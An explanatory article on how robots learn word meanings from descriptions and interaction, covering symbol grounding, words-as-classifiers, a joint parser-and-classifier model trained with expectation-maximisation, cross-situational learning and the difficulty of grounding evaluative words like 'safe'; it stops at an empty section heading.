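# How robots learn the meaning of evaluative words from descriptions and interaction

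## What a robot has to learn when it learns a word

Grounded language learning, a field between robotics and language processing, studies how a machine can connect words to the objects, properties and actions they stand for. Usually a person teaches the machine, which gets its evidence from its own sensors. Most of the work deals with descriptive words, such as the names of objects, colours and shapes. But people who share a home with a robot will also tell it that something is safe, harmful, tidy or good, and it is much less clear how a robot could learn what these words mean.

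In a kitchen, a teacher points at a mug on the counter and says "the yellow one". A minute later the teacher points at a pan handle that sticks out over the edge of the stove and says "that isn't safe".

The robot receives some speech, a stream of sensor readings and the sight of a moving hand. In *Learning from Unscripted Deictic Gesture and Language for Human-Robot Interactions* (2014), Matuszek, Bo and colleagues recorded people indicating objects on a table in front of a depth camera, which measures distance as well as colour. Software removed the tabletop from the image, grouped the remaining points into objects and found the front edge of the speaker's hand. For every object in every video frame, it stored four distances from the hand, one along each of three axes and one in a straight line. The speech became a list of words. Such a recording does not mark which movement is the pointing,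 or which word goes with which property. Some people circled a group of objects with a finger, others used both hands or swept an open palm over the table, and the gesture did not always coincide with the words.

A robot that has learned "yellow" should be able to find the yellow cup on a shelf it has never seen before. Matuszek, FitzGerald and colleagues (2012) test this kind of understanding in *A Joint Model of Language and Perception for Grounded Attribute Learning*. They give the system a sentence such as "Here are the yellow ones" and a set of objects, and it has to pick out the right subset.

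The requirement is harder to specify for "that isn't safe." The robot should turn the handle inwards and notice the next handle that sticks out. It should probably also object to a full kettle at the edge of the counter, which looks nothing like a pan handle, but leave the same pan alone when it hangs cold on a hook with its handle in the air. The teacher's remark is sound advice. The American Burn Association's *Cooking Safety for All* (2025) advises cooks to turn handles toward the back of the stove so that nobody bumps them, and a Turkish hospital study, *Pediatric scalp, face and neck burns in a referral pediatric burn centre*, lists the same habit among the standard measures against burns in children. But the danger is that someone will knock the handle and spill the hot contents. Since that hasn't happened, the camera registers only a handle, an edge and perhaps a flame. The word "that"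 is also a problem, because pointing picks out an object, while the fault lies in the relation between the handle, the edge, the heat and the people walking past.

### The symbol grounding problem

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gave the general difficulty of connecting words to the world its standard name. Harnad defines a symbol system as a set of tokens that a machine combines by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. Suppose someone had to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone. Every entry would lead only to more characters. A codebreaker with a first language and some knowledge of the world might still manage it. Harnad thinks someone learning Chinese this way as a first language could not, and a purely symbolic program is in that position. Storing the sentences "lemons are yellow" and "yellow is a colour" would not help it find the mug.

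Harnad's proposed solution starts with the senses. A system first needs analog copies of its sensory input, which let it judge how alike two inputs are. These copies are too numerous and blend into one another too much to be named directly, so the system must reduce them to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from everything they could be confused with. Names attach to these reduced representations, and further words can then be defined by combining names. A learner that can already recognise horses and stripes needs only the description "horse with stripes" to recognise a zebra on first sight. Harnad did not have a worked-out mechanism for finding the right features, but suggested neural networks as a natural candidate.

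For a robot, grounding is the connection between a word and what the robot senses, does or undergoes that lets it apply the word to the world. Researchers disagree about whether every language system needs grounding. Harnad conceded in a footnote that an automated dictionary can do its job without grounded symbols, and expected the gains to come in robotics and machine vision. Kennington and Schlangen (2025), in *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, hold that if a model's representation of "red" comes only from text, it contains nothing of what red looks like. They also cite Reto Gubelmann, who argued in 2024 that language models do not need symbol grounding. A kitchen robot needs it either way, because it has to find the mug.

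Another of Harnad's footnotes, which borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, applies more directly to the pan handle. People might use the word "gold" for a shiny yellow metal and later come across fool's gold, which is shiny and yellow too. They would have to look for new features, but "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out all along. So the features a learner begins with are provisional. A robot that ties "isn't safe" to long thin things jutting over edges has made this kind of start, but it is an open question what would prompt it to replace those features with better ones.

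### Words as classifiers

Harnad's feature detector corresponds closely to a classifier in machine learning. A percept is the sensor data about an object or scene, usually a list of numbers, $x$. An attribute is a property that a word can express, such as yellow, heavy or dangerous. An attribute classifier is a function that takes a percept and returns the probability that the attribute applies.

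The words-as-classifiers proposal goes one step further and identifies the meaning of the word with that function. Schlangen, Zarrieß and Kennington (2015), in *Resolving References to Objects in Photographs using the Words-As-Classifiers Model*, write it as

$$[\![w]\!] = \lambda x.\, f_w(x)$$

which reads: the meaning of the word $w$ is the function that takes an object's features $x$ and returns a score for how appropriate $w$ is to that object. Their classifiers are logistic regressions, so that

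$$f_w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_w \cdot x + b_w)}}$$

Each word has its own weights $\theta_w$ and its own constant $b_w$, and learning the word means finding them.

To interpret a phrase, the system runs each word's classifier on every candidate object, rescales each word's scores to sum to one, multiplies each object's scores together and picks the object with the highest product. Suppose the counter holds a yellow mug, a yellow sponge and a blue mug. The classifier for "yellow" returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the one for "mug" returns 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The products are 0.81, 0.08 and 0.08. After rescaling, the yellow mug has about 84% of the probability, so the system takes "the yellow mug" to refer to it.

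Schlangen and colleagues trained such classifiers on large collections of photographs in which people had described marked regions. The method chose the right object 65% of the time on one collection, with about five marked objects per picture, and 43% of the time on another, with longer descriptions. Neural systems from the same period that processed the whole phrase at once reached 73% and 61%. The gap is small enough that the word-by-word approach still seems reasonable for short phrases. It can also work from very little data. Kennington and Schlangen describe a robot that often learned a word from a single use and several camera frames of the object.

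Errors in the training examples may matter more for "safe" than for "yellow". If someone calls an object "the red box", it becomes a positive example for "the", "red" and "box". Negative examples are scarcer. Matuszek points out in the 2018 overview *Grounded Language Learning* that hardly anyone describes a lemon as "not an apple", and that "this is a lemon" does not imply that the thing isn't yellow. Schlangen and colleagues therefore assumed that an object nobody had described with a word could serve as a negative example for it, and drew five of these at random for each positive one. They knew the assumption was false in general. For colours, the occasional error slightly reduces accuracy. For "dangerous", the effect could be much worse, because a teacher who gives warnings says nothing about most of the kitchen, and any hazard the teacher overlooked could be used as an example of something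 harmless.

Schlangen and colleagues doubt that the approach suits prepositions and other function words. Kennington and Schlangen say composition is the weak point, since each classifier learns somewhat independently of the words around it. The input need not be an image, and they mention classifiers that took simulated muscle activations instead. For "safe", the most important limit is that $f_w$ returns the same number for any two situations that produce the same $x$. A pan of hot oil and a pan of cold water can look alike to a camera, and if they do, more training on camera images won't help the classifier tell them apart.

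### Evaluative, thin and thick words

A speaker uses an evaluative word to rate something as good, bad, safe or harmful, not just to describe it. Philosophers divide such words into thin and thick, terms that go back to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thin words, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate and convey little else, while thick words, such as "cruel" and "reckless", also carry substantial descriptive content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "selfish", which applies to a bad act only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of "courageous", which both praises a person and describes them as willing to face risk.

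Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation belongs to the meaning of a thick word or only to the way people normally use it, and it may be vague whether "honest" is evaluative at all. "Safe" and "dangerous" are best treated as thick. How likely the pan is to tip is a matter of fact, but which injuries are worth worrying about and how much risk is acceptable are also matters of value.

Thick words seem easier for a classifier to learn, since their descriptive part gives the sensors something to detect. "Good" gives them much less, because a good knife and a person who is good with children have no visible property in common. Multiplying a score for "good" by a score for "knife" does not help either. That would find things that are good and are also knives, but the sharp edge that makes a knife good would make a toy terrible.

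According to *value laden*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, a category is value-laden when an agent could not reliably draw its boundary without a lot of information about what people want. Even a word that doesn't sound evaluative, such as "poison," can name such a category, since two people who agree on everything vodka does to the body can still disagree about whether it is a poison. The entry uses such cases to argue that a small set of training examples may fail to convey the intended boundary.

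### A scale of attributes

Attribute words differ in the evidence needed to show that they apply. The scale below runs from properties that can be confirmed by looking at the object to those for which observing the object is not enough. It is a way to order words, not an established taxonomy, and a word can belong to more than one step.

| Step | Example | Evidence that the word applies |
|---|---|---|
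| Visible | yellow | The colour of the surface, in ordinary light |
| Felt by handling | heavy | The effort of lifting the object, compared with others |
| Dispositional | fragile | What happens, or would happen, when something strikes or drops it |
| Dependent on consequences | dangerous | What is likely to follow, for whom, and how bad it would be |
| Dependent on a standard or norm | harmful, tidy | The facts of the case, together with a baseline, rule or custom to judge them by |

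From the second step on, the robot has to act to get its evidence. Deb Roy and colleagues built a robot arm called Ripley, and *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) reports that they defined "heavy" and "light" for it by how easily it could lift an object compared with others. A photograph of a closed milk carton doesn't show how easily the arm could lift it.

Fragility is harder to test. A wine glass is fragile even while it stands untouched on the shelf, but the decisive test destroys it, so the robot has to rely on what happened to similar glasses or on milder experiments. *Language Bootstrapping* (2017) describes such milder experiments with Baltazar, a humanoid torso that grasped, tapped and touched objects. The robot recorded how fast the object and its own hand moved, separately and relative to each other, and whether the contact sensors in its hand stayed active. From these trials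 it learned which effects to expect from which actions on which objects. The trials broke nothing, but a word like "fragile" requires the same kind of knowledge, namely how an object with certain features will respond to a certain action.

To learn what "dangerous" means, a robot also has to make predictions about people. *EMBGuard* (2026), a safety check for the actions that robots plan, has a model name the hazard separately from the harm. The hazard is a physical thing or condition in the scene, such as a sharp knife or a wet floor, and the harm is the cut or fall that could result. A robot can often find the hazard with a camera, but how dangerous it is depends on who is around and what they are likely to do. Much of the evidence for that comes from other people's accidents. In the Turkish burns study, for example, scalds made up 60.9% of the burns to children's scalps, faces and necks.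 A robot could not responsibly gather such figures by waiting for accidents in its own kitchen.

At the last step, a robot may know all the consequences and still not know whether the word applies. Two people can look at the same counter, agree on where every object is and what will come of it, and disagree about whether the counter is tidy. To settle the question, the robot would need to know whose kitchen it is and how that person wants it kept. "Harmful" needs a different kind of standard, because calling an act harmful usually means that it left someone worse off than an alternative would have, and the speaker seldom says what the alternative is.

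Words lower on the scale also depend on standards. The boundary between yellow and orange is partly a matter of convention, and a heavy mug weighs less than a light table. The higher a word is on the scale, the less a robot can tell from perception alone whether it applies. Matuszek called the move from descriptive language to more abstract and intent-driven language the biggest challenge ahead for the field. To judge how large that challenge is, we need to know how a robot first learns an attribute word when nobody tells it which property the word names, and how far up the scale the same methods work.

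## Learning a new attribute with latent classifiers and expectation-maximisation

Suppose a teacher points at a red cube and says "this one is dax", a word the robot has never heard. "Dax" could name a colour or a shape, mean the same as "toy", or mean very little. The robot starts without knowing which kind of property, if any, the word describes, and without a classifier that picks out dax things. If it knew that "dax" was a colour word, it could train a classifier on the colours of the things the teacher calls dax, and if it already had a classifier, it could check whether that classifier relied on colour or on shape.

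In 2012, Matuszek and colleagues built a system that learns visual classifiers and a sentence parser jointly, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. Later systems have replaced most of the parts, but many keep the overall design, and the original is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The model

A training example consists of a sentence $x$, the set $O$ of objects on the table, and the subset $G$ that the teacher indicates. (Here $x$ is a whole sentence and no longer a percept.) After training, the robot gets only $x$ and $O$ and has to find $G$.

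Two other quantities matter, and the training data contain neither of them. One is the sentence's logical form, $z$, a formal expression that picks out objects. For "Here are the yellow ones" it should be

$$z = \lambda o.\, \mathrm{color}(o, \mathrm{yellow})$$

which stands for the set of all objects $o$ whose colour is yellow. The other is $w$, a complete list of the classifiers' verdicts on the scene. It has one entry, true or false, for every pairing of an object with a classifier. Five objects and twelve classifiers give 60 entries, and so about a billion billion possible lists. Matuszek and colleagues call each such list a possible world. Since nobody observes $z$ or $w$, they are latent variables. For each combination of the two, the joint probability with $G$ is a product of three factors, and the model adds up these products over all combinations:

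$$P(G \mid x, O) = \sum_{z,\,w} P(z \mid x)\; P(w \mid O)\; P(G \mid z, w)$$

The parser computes $P(z \mid x)$ using a combinatory categorial grammar, in which every word has an entry specifying what it can combine with and what it adds to the logical form. For example, the entry for "half-pipe" adds the constant "arch". Most sentences have several possible parses. The parser scores each one with a weighted sum of features, such as which entries it uses, then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them.

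$P(w \mid O)$ comes from the classifiers. They are logistic regressions, like the word classifiers of Schlangen and colleagues, and each takes the list $\phi(o)$ of an object's features. The model treats their verdicts as independent of one another, so the probability of a possible world is a product over all objects and all classifiers:

$$P(w \mid O) = \prod_{o \in O}\prod_{c \in C} P(w_{o,c} \mid o)$$

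$P(G \mid z, w)$ equals 1 if the logical form, applied to that possible world, selects exactly the objects in $G$, and 0 otherwise. For example, it equals 0 for an interpretation that selects only four of the five yellow blocks.

The parser doesn't receive the objects and the classifiers don't receive the sentence, so they affect each other only through this check. Matuszek explains in the 2018 overview that observing $G$ makes $z$ and $w$ depend on each other. If the teacher points at the cube and the logical form consists of a single colour classifier, that classifier must have returned true for the cube and false for every other object.

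With arbitrary logical expressions, the sum over possible worlds could be intractable. But the grammar in the 2012 system produces only conjunctions of properties of single objects, such as "red and cube-shaped". For any one logical form the sum then shrinks to a short product:

$$P(G \mid z, O) = \prod_{o \in G} p_o \prod_{o \in O\setminus G}(1-p_o)$$

Here $p_o$ is the probability that every classifier named in $z$ returns true for object $o$. A good interpretation makes $p_o$ high for the objects the teacher pointed at and low for the rest.

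### Fitting the model without labels

Training looks for the parser weights $\Theta^L$ and classifier weights $\Theta^P$ that make the teacher's actual selections as probable as possible. Over $n$ examples, the quantity to maximise is the marginal log-likelihood:

$$LL = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(G_i \mid x_i, O_i; \Theta^L, \Theta^P)$$

"Marginal" means that the latent variables have been summed out. If every sentence were labelled with its logical form and every object with the correct classifier outputs, the problem would split into two routine tasks, training a parser and training some logistic regressions.

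Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a method for when such labels are missing. It alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, the system uses its current weights to calculate how probable each combination of logical form and possible world is, given what the teacher indicated:

$$P(z, w \mid x, O, G) = \frac{P(z \mid x)\,P(w \mid O)\,P(G \mid z, w)}{\sum_{z'}\sum_{w'} P(z' \mid x)\,P(w' \mid O)\,P(G \mid z', w')}$$

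In the maximisation step, the algorithm uses these probabilities as weighted labels to improve the classifier's weights. The improved weights then produce better estimates in the next expectation step, and the two steps repeat.

For a classifier $c$, the improvement on one example points in the direction

$$\Delta_c = \sum_{z,w} P(z, w \mid x, O, G) \sum_{o \in O} \left[\, w_{o,c} - P(w_{o,c}=1 \mid o)\, \right] \phi(o)$$

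The term in square brackets is the difference between the truth value in that possible world and the probability the classifier currently returns. If a likely interpretation requires "true" for the cube and the classifier returns only 0.5, the update moves the classifier's weights towards the cube's features. An interpretation that fails the check has probability zero and contributes nothing. Similarly, the parser's update strengthens the features of parses that account for the teacher's selection and weakens the features of parses that looked likely only before the selection was taken into account.

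Matuszek and colleagues call their procedure "EM-like". Textbook EM goes through all the data before each maximisation, whereas theirs takes a small step after every scene, which suits a robot that learns while someone is talking to it. They went through the training data ten times, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and shrank slightly at each update, and kept only the highest-scoring parses of each sentence. The shrinking steps guarantee that the weights settle, but they may settle on a poor solution because the likelihood can have several peaks.

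The system must also train on a small set of examples labelled with logical forms and verdicts before it processes any unknown words. This gives it a basic grammar and a few working classifiers.

### How an unknown word gets a meaning

When the training sentences contain unknown words, the system creates $k$ new classifiers, which at first return 0.5 for every object. Each classifier gets a new constant in the logical language, with a placeholder name such as NEW0. The system then pairs every unknown word with every new constant and with the meanings already in its lexicon. A word can also take a null meaning, which adds nothing to the logical form. All these pairings start with a weight of 0, so the parser favours none of them. Matuszek describes the competing classifiers as hypotheses about the word, which may name a colour or a shape, or be a synonym of a word the robot knows. Once one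 hypothesis is strong enough, the system discards the others.

An invented example shows how evidence distinguishes two hypotheses. Suppose "dax" could name either a new colour classifier or a new shape classifier, and both are equally likely at the start. In scene 1, the teacher indicates a red cube and leaves out two blue balls. Both classifiers return 0.5 for all three objects, so the selection has probability $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ under either hypothesis. The scene doesn't distinguish the hypotheses, because the only red object is also the only cube.

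But the scene does change the classifiers, moving the colour classifier towards red and away from blue, and the shape classifier towards cubes and away from balls. Suppose the colour classifier now returns 0.7 for red and 0.3 for blue, and the shape classifier returns 0.7 for cubes and 0.3 for balls.

In scene 2 the teacher says "dax" again, indicates a red ball and leaves out a blue cube. The colour classifier returns 0.7 for the red ball, and it returns 0.3 for the blue cube, so the chance that it correctly rejects the cube is also 0.7. The shape classifier gives the ball only 0.3 and has only a 0.3 chance of rejecting the cube. The likelihoods are therefore

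$$\text{colour: } 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49 \qquad \text{shape: } 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

and the posterior probability that "dax" is a colour word is

$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 0.84$$

In line with these proportions, the next update gives the colour classifier 84% of a full-strength correction, in the same direction as before. The shape classifier gets 16%, and its correction now favours balls, which partly undoes what it learned in scene 1.

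The steps in the real system are much smaller than in this example. If redness were a single feature with the value 1, a learning rate of 0.1 would move the colour classifier's output for the red cube from 0.5 to only about 0.506 after scene 1. The posterior of 0.84 also carries over only partly to the next scene. It raises the parser's weight for the colour meaning by about 0.034 and lowers the weight for the shape meaning by the same amount, so the next scene would start from odds of about 52 to 48. Because the steps are small, the system needs many scenes and repeated passes, but one misleading scene does little damage.

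If every dax thing were a red cube and everything else a blue ball, the robot could not tell whether "dax" meant red or cube-shaped, however often the teacher said the word. The teacher has to include objects that combine colour and shape differently, such as a red ball or a blue cube.

The null meaning fits best when the rest of the sentence already explains the selection. Suppose the robot hears "this is a red thing" with a red block indicated and a blue one left out, and its existing classifier for "red" returns 0.9 for the red block and 0.1 for the blue one. If "thing" adds nothing, the probability of the selection is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If "thing" names a new classifier that still returns 0.5 for everything, each block's probability of being selected is halved, and the probability of the selection falls to $0.45 \times 0.95 \approx 0.43$. A classifier that returned "true" for every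 object would fit as well as the null meaning, but the robot would have to train it first. Existing meanings have a similar advantage over new classifiers. If "scarlet" is a new word and the classifier for "red" is already accurate, using that classifier for "scarlet" explains the scene immediately.

Matuszek and colleagues print some of the weights from a training run, in which NEW0 to NEW2 were colour classifiers and NEW3 to NEW5 were shape classifiers:

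| Word | Strongest pairing | Weight | Next strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | NEW0 (colour) | 3.27 | null, 0.00 |
| green | NEW2 (colour) | 3.47 | null, 0.00 |
| cube | NEW5 (shape) | 2.78 | NEW1 (colour), 0.31 |
| triangle | NEW3 (shape) | 1.92 | NEW0 (colour), 0.34 |
| arch | NEW4 (shape) | 0.60 | NEW2 (colour), 0.09 |
| thing | null | 0.29 | all others, 0.00 |

Because the parser exponentiates its scores, a lead of 3.27 means odds of about 26 to 1 before the robot looks at the scene, other things being equal. The odds for "arch" over its nearest rival are much lower, at less than 2 to 1. "Triangle" also has a slight positive weight for NEW0, the classifier that became associated with "red". The paper doesn't explain this weight, but one would expect it if many triangles in the training scenes happened to be red.

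### What the experiment found

The data came from short depth-camera videos of a person gesturing at some of the toys on a table, including wooden blocks, plastic food and building bricks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, described the objects the person was pointing at. The dataset had 142 scenes and 1,003 annotated sentences, and the descriptions covered six colours and six shapes.

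Matuszek and colleagues used six of the twelve attributes for the labelled head start and kept the other six as new. They trained on 80% of the data for the new attributes and tested on the remaining 20%. In this phase the system received no logical forms and no verdicts, and nothing told it which words were colours and which were shapes. Its only labels were the sets of indicated objects. The results are averages over ten runs with the training data in different random orders:

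| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Vision, with a simple language model | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Language, with no new classifiers | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Precision is the share of selected objects that were correct, recall is the share of correct objects that the system selected, and F1 combines the two.

The researchers gave the vision-only system a hand-written thesaurus that the joint model lacked. It listed about five ways of referring to each colour and shape, and they trained one classifier per group of synonyms. The objects this system selected were usually correct, but it missed more than half of those it should have selected. The language-only system kept its original parser and skipped every word it did not know, so many of its parses selected no objects. The comparison supports joint training, but both alternatives are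 deliberately weakened versions of the same system, and the test was easy because it covered only twelve attributes of toys on a table.

In one sample trial, the new colour classifiers were 97% accurate and the new shape classifiers 74%. The system sometimes confused cubes with cylinders. It learned synonyms about as well as new attributes. When the researchers replaced familiar words with new ones for the same colours and shapes, the system paired the new words with the existing classifiers.

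The system needed this head start because, with fewer than about 150 labelled sentences, its initial grammar covered too little English for it to make use of sentences with unknown words. Above that number, performance was fairly stable. The figure comes from a single split of the data, and it refers to the labelled sentences needed to get started, not the examples needed for each new word. A household robot would still need some grammar built in, though Matuszek and colleagues suggested that a dialogue with a teacher might one day replace the labelled set.

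### What replaced the features and the parser

The 2012 grammar could not express relations between objects. *Jointly Learning to Parse and Perceive* (Krishnamurthy and Kollar, 2013) presented a model that handles statements such as "blue mug on the table", where "on" relates the mug to the table.

The division of features into colour and shape lasted longer. Matuszek acknowledged in 2018 that the learner still needed predefined categories of attribute, with suitable features for each. In practice this meant training several classifiers for every word. "Arch", for example, would have one that treated it as a colour, one as a shape and one as a type of object.

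Pillai, Matuszek and Ferraro (2021), in *Neural Variational Learning for Grounded Language Acquisition*, dropped these categories. They joined all the visual features of an object into one list and compressed it into a short summary with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. They then trained one classifier per word on the summary. On a set of 72 objects, this reached an average F1 of 0.713, against 0.706 for classifiers with predefined categories and 0.607 for joining the features without compressing them. The difference between the top two averages is too small to matter, but the score for the hardest word rose from 0.246 to 0.456. So a learner doesn't need to be told that colours and shapes are separate kinds of thing if it has a good summary of what the camera records.

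The parser changed as well. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, kept the division of labour between a parser, a set of classifiers and a step that runs the logical form on the scene, but used neural networks for the first two. Their system learns from images paired with questions and answers, such as "What is the shape of the red object?" and "cube". For each attribute, such as shape, a network maps the object to a point in a space where every shape word has its own vector. The probability that object $o$ is a cube depends on how closely the two align:

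$$P(\text{cube} \mid o) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\langle \mathrm{ShapeOf}(o),\, v_{\text{cube}}\rangle - \gamma}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the angle brackets measure similarity, and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are constants that shift and scale the result. The visual networks learn by gradient descent from wrong answers. The parser learns by trial and error, with a reward of 1 when its logical form leads to the right answer and 0 when it does not, so nobody has to label any logical forms. The training questions start with scenes of at most three objects and get harder in stages, which Mao and colleagues found essential. On computer-generated pictures of simple solids, the classifiers were about 99% accurate for every object property. They were less accurate for spatial relations, because no question asked about those directly.

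Language models have since replaced much of the parser. In *What's Left?* (2023), a language model translates sentences into first-order logic, and the system sets up a trainable module for each concept in the translation. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, describe this as one of several ways to avoid a fixed list of concepts. Another is to use grammar. If "orange" occurs as an adjective, the learner can infer that it names a property of objects and create a concept for it. They also list open problems. Most systems handle relations between only two or three objects, and most can add new concepts but cannot revise old ones, which a robot in Harnad's fool's gold case would need to do.

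### Learning words across several situations

Using scene 2 to resolve an ambiguity in scene 1 has a longer history in the study of children. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "white", "running" or "dinner", and the linguist cannot tell which from one scene. Cross-situational learning is the proposal that learners resolve this by comparing the situations in which they hear a word.

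Siskind (1996) turned the idea into an algorithm in *A computational study of cross-situational techniques for learning word-to-meaning mappings*. For each sentence, the learner has a set of guesses about what the speaker might mean. If it hears "John lifted the ball" and "Mary lifted the block" and guesses correctly both times, the two meanings share only CAUSE, GO and UP, so the meaning of "lifted" can't include anything else. Other rules use what the learner already knows. For example, if it knows that "John", "the" and "ball" cannot contribute CAUSE, then "lifted" must.

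The algorithm intersects sets instead of counting how often words and observations coincide, because people often say "open" when nothing is opening, so the correlation between the word and the event may be low. In the largest simulation, Siskind's program processed about 1.4 million artificial sentences built from 10,000 words and learned 81% of the 16,800 word senses. In a smaller simulation, it eventually learned most new words from one or two uses.

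Siskind's learner already has symbols such as CAUSE and UP and only has to find out which words express them, whereas Matuszek and colleagues' 2012 robot also has to build the classifier for a new attribute. Siskind's learner gives an empty meaning to any word its symbols can't express. Siskind notes that the method depends on the learner's guesses including the correct meaning fairly often, and that this may not happen for abstract words.

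The robot Baltazar learned words by counting. In *Language Bootstrapping*, Salvi and colleagues added 49 words to the network in which it stored what it had learned from grasping, tapping and touching objects. They composed five descriptions for each of 254 trials, such as "He taps the green square and the square is sliding", and two people read them aloud. The model ignores word order and factorises as

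$$P(X, W) = p(X)\prod_{w_i \in W} p(w_i \mid X_{w_i})$$

where $X$ covers the actions, features and effects, and $X_{w_i}$ is the small group of them on which the word $w_i$ depends. A search procedure chooses that group for each word, and the probabilities come from how often the word occurs in each combination.

The robot linked colour, shape and size words to the right features when it learned from exact transcripts, but speech recognition errors added some spurious links. It linked words for grasping to the speed of its hand, because only grasping involved fast hand movements. It linked "and" and "but" to the speed of the hand and the object and to how long they stayed in contact. The descriptions used "but" when an action failed, as in "grasping the ball but the ball is still", and grasping failed more often than the other actions. The network had nothing that represented failure or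 a disappointed expectation, so the robot linked "but" to the movements that accompanied failure. Other words, such as "just" and "robot", remained unlinked because nothing in the network corresponded to them.

Recent work applies the same idea to video from cameras worn by young children. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,441 hours of this video from 48 children. The best model picked the right picture out of four for a word 81.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It used visual features learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. Models that learned visual features only from the children's videos did much worse, even with the same words and the same method of matching words to images. Much of the success therefore depended on visual features learned before any word learning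 began.

Most speech was also useless for this purpose. An automatic check found that only about 10% of the video frames came with an utterance about something visible, and training on these alone raised the score to 88.8%. Pal, Banerjee and Pani (2026), in *GAVAGAI*, tested what happens when a learner cannot ignore the other speech. They used recordings of one child and again asked models to choose among four pictures. A model trained only to predict captions scored 32.4%. Forcing the model to match every word to some region of the image lowered the score to 28.1%. Their simulations suggest this happens because words with no visible referent become attached to things that are nearly always in view, such as hands and the floor. Allowing a word to match nothing raised the score to 41.5%, and limiting how many words could share a region raised it further, to 48.7%. The null meaning in the 2012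 model is therefore useful for more than words like "thing".

A drawback is that the model discards some meaningful words along with the filler. Pal and colleagues give "are you hungry" as an example of speech in which the important word should match nothing. That is the right outcome for a model that learns the names of visible things, even though "hungry" has a meaning.

### What would happen to "safe"

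Matuszek and colleagues did not try to teach their system evaluative words, so we can only infer from the model's structure how it would handle "safe". The system can pair a word with a colour classifier, a shape classifier, a meaning it already has, or nothing. Its choice for "safe" would depend largely on the sentences in which the teacher uses the word.

If the teacher says "this is the safe red cup" and there is only one red cup, "red" and "cup" already identify it, so the learner should give "safe" the null meaning, as it does for "thing". If the teacher says "these are the safe ones" and points at some of the objects on the counter, the null meaning cannot explain the choice, because the other words do not distinguish between the objects. The learner then has to use whichever colour or shape best fits the selection. If the safe things in the training scenes were mostly wooden spoons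 and plastic cups, and the unsafe ones mostly knives and steel pans, "safe" might come to mean "not grey" or "rounded". A classifier that relied on these proxy features might score well as long as the test scenes contained similar objects.

More training would not necessarily correct this. If a hot pan and a cold one look alike, each classifier assigns both the same probability $p$ of being safe. When the teacher calls only the cold pan safe, the probability that a classifier accepts the cold pan and rejects the hot one is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25.

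The grammar is also limiting because its logical forms consist only of properties of single objects. They cannot express that a handle sticks out over an edge or that a child is within reach of it. The grammar has no negation either, so "that isn't safe" has no correct logical form.

A heat sensor would help with the two pans, since the robot could then create temperature classifiers and pair "safe" with one of them. It would still classify a cold knife in a toddler's hand as safe, though. Later systems have more features to choose from, and those built on pretrained vision models have many more. A language model can also give "safe" a separate symbol as soon as the word appears. But the learner still has to fit a classifier to that symbol, and if it trains only on pictures of things people call safe, it can learn only what those things look like.

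## What the teacher's descriptions, corrections and answers add

If a teacher only points at things and describes them, the robot has to work out everything else from many scenes. Human teachers also answer questions, object when something goes wrong and state general rules. Their answers, objections and rules give the robot evidence that another description would not, and some of these look more promising for teaching "dangerous" than any number of labelled pictures.

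### Descriptions and the missing negatives

"This is a lemon" gives the robot a positive example of "lemon" but no negative example of "yellow", because speakers leave out much of what they could say. Pillai and Matuszek (2018), in *Unsupervised Selection of Negative Examples for Grounded Language Learning*, found that people often called cucumbers green but never called them cylindrical. A classifier needs negative examples as well as positive ones, because if it trains only on things that people call yellow, it can get every example right by returning "yellow" for everything.

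A single description omits a lot, but Matuszek argues that a large set of descriptions of the same object is likely to be more complete. Pillai and Matuszek collected 3,055 short descriptions of 72 objects (fruit, vegetables and toy blocks), about 42 per object, and joined all the descriptions of each object into one document. They then chose the words worth learning with a standard measure of how strongly a word $t$ characterises a document $d$:

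$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d) = \mathrm{tf}(t,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$ counts how often the word occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document scores zero. This removes words like "picture" and "look", which people use when describing almost anything. Of nearly 20,000 different words, 230 remained.

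To find negative examples, the system uses a neural network to turn each document into a list of 2,000 numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For "yellow", the positive examples are all the objects that anyone described as yellow, and the negative examples are the objects whose documents are least similar to those of the positive examples. The system can make this comparison before it has connected any word to what the camera records.

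As a check, Pillai and Matuszek asked people which of two objects was more like a third. The majority of five judges agreed with the description-based ranking in 84% of 360 comparisons. The resulting classifiers were also more accurate on average than classifiers whose negative examples were chosen at random, or were all the objects that nobody had described with the word. These simpler methods also did fairly well, and the collection was small. The classifier for "white" was less accurate because people kept mentioning the white background.

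For "dangerous", this method would probably choose unhelpful negative examples. Given a pan of hot oil, it might choose a banana, because people describe the two so differently. The robot would learn much more from the same pan when it is cold, but people would describe the pan in nearly the same words either way, so the cold pan would be one of the last objects the method picked.

### Questions from the robot

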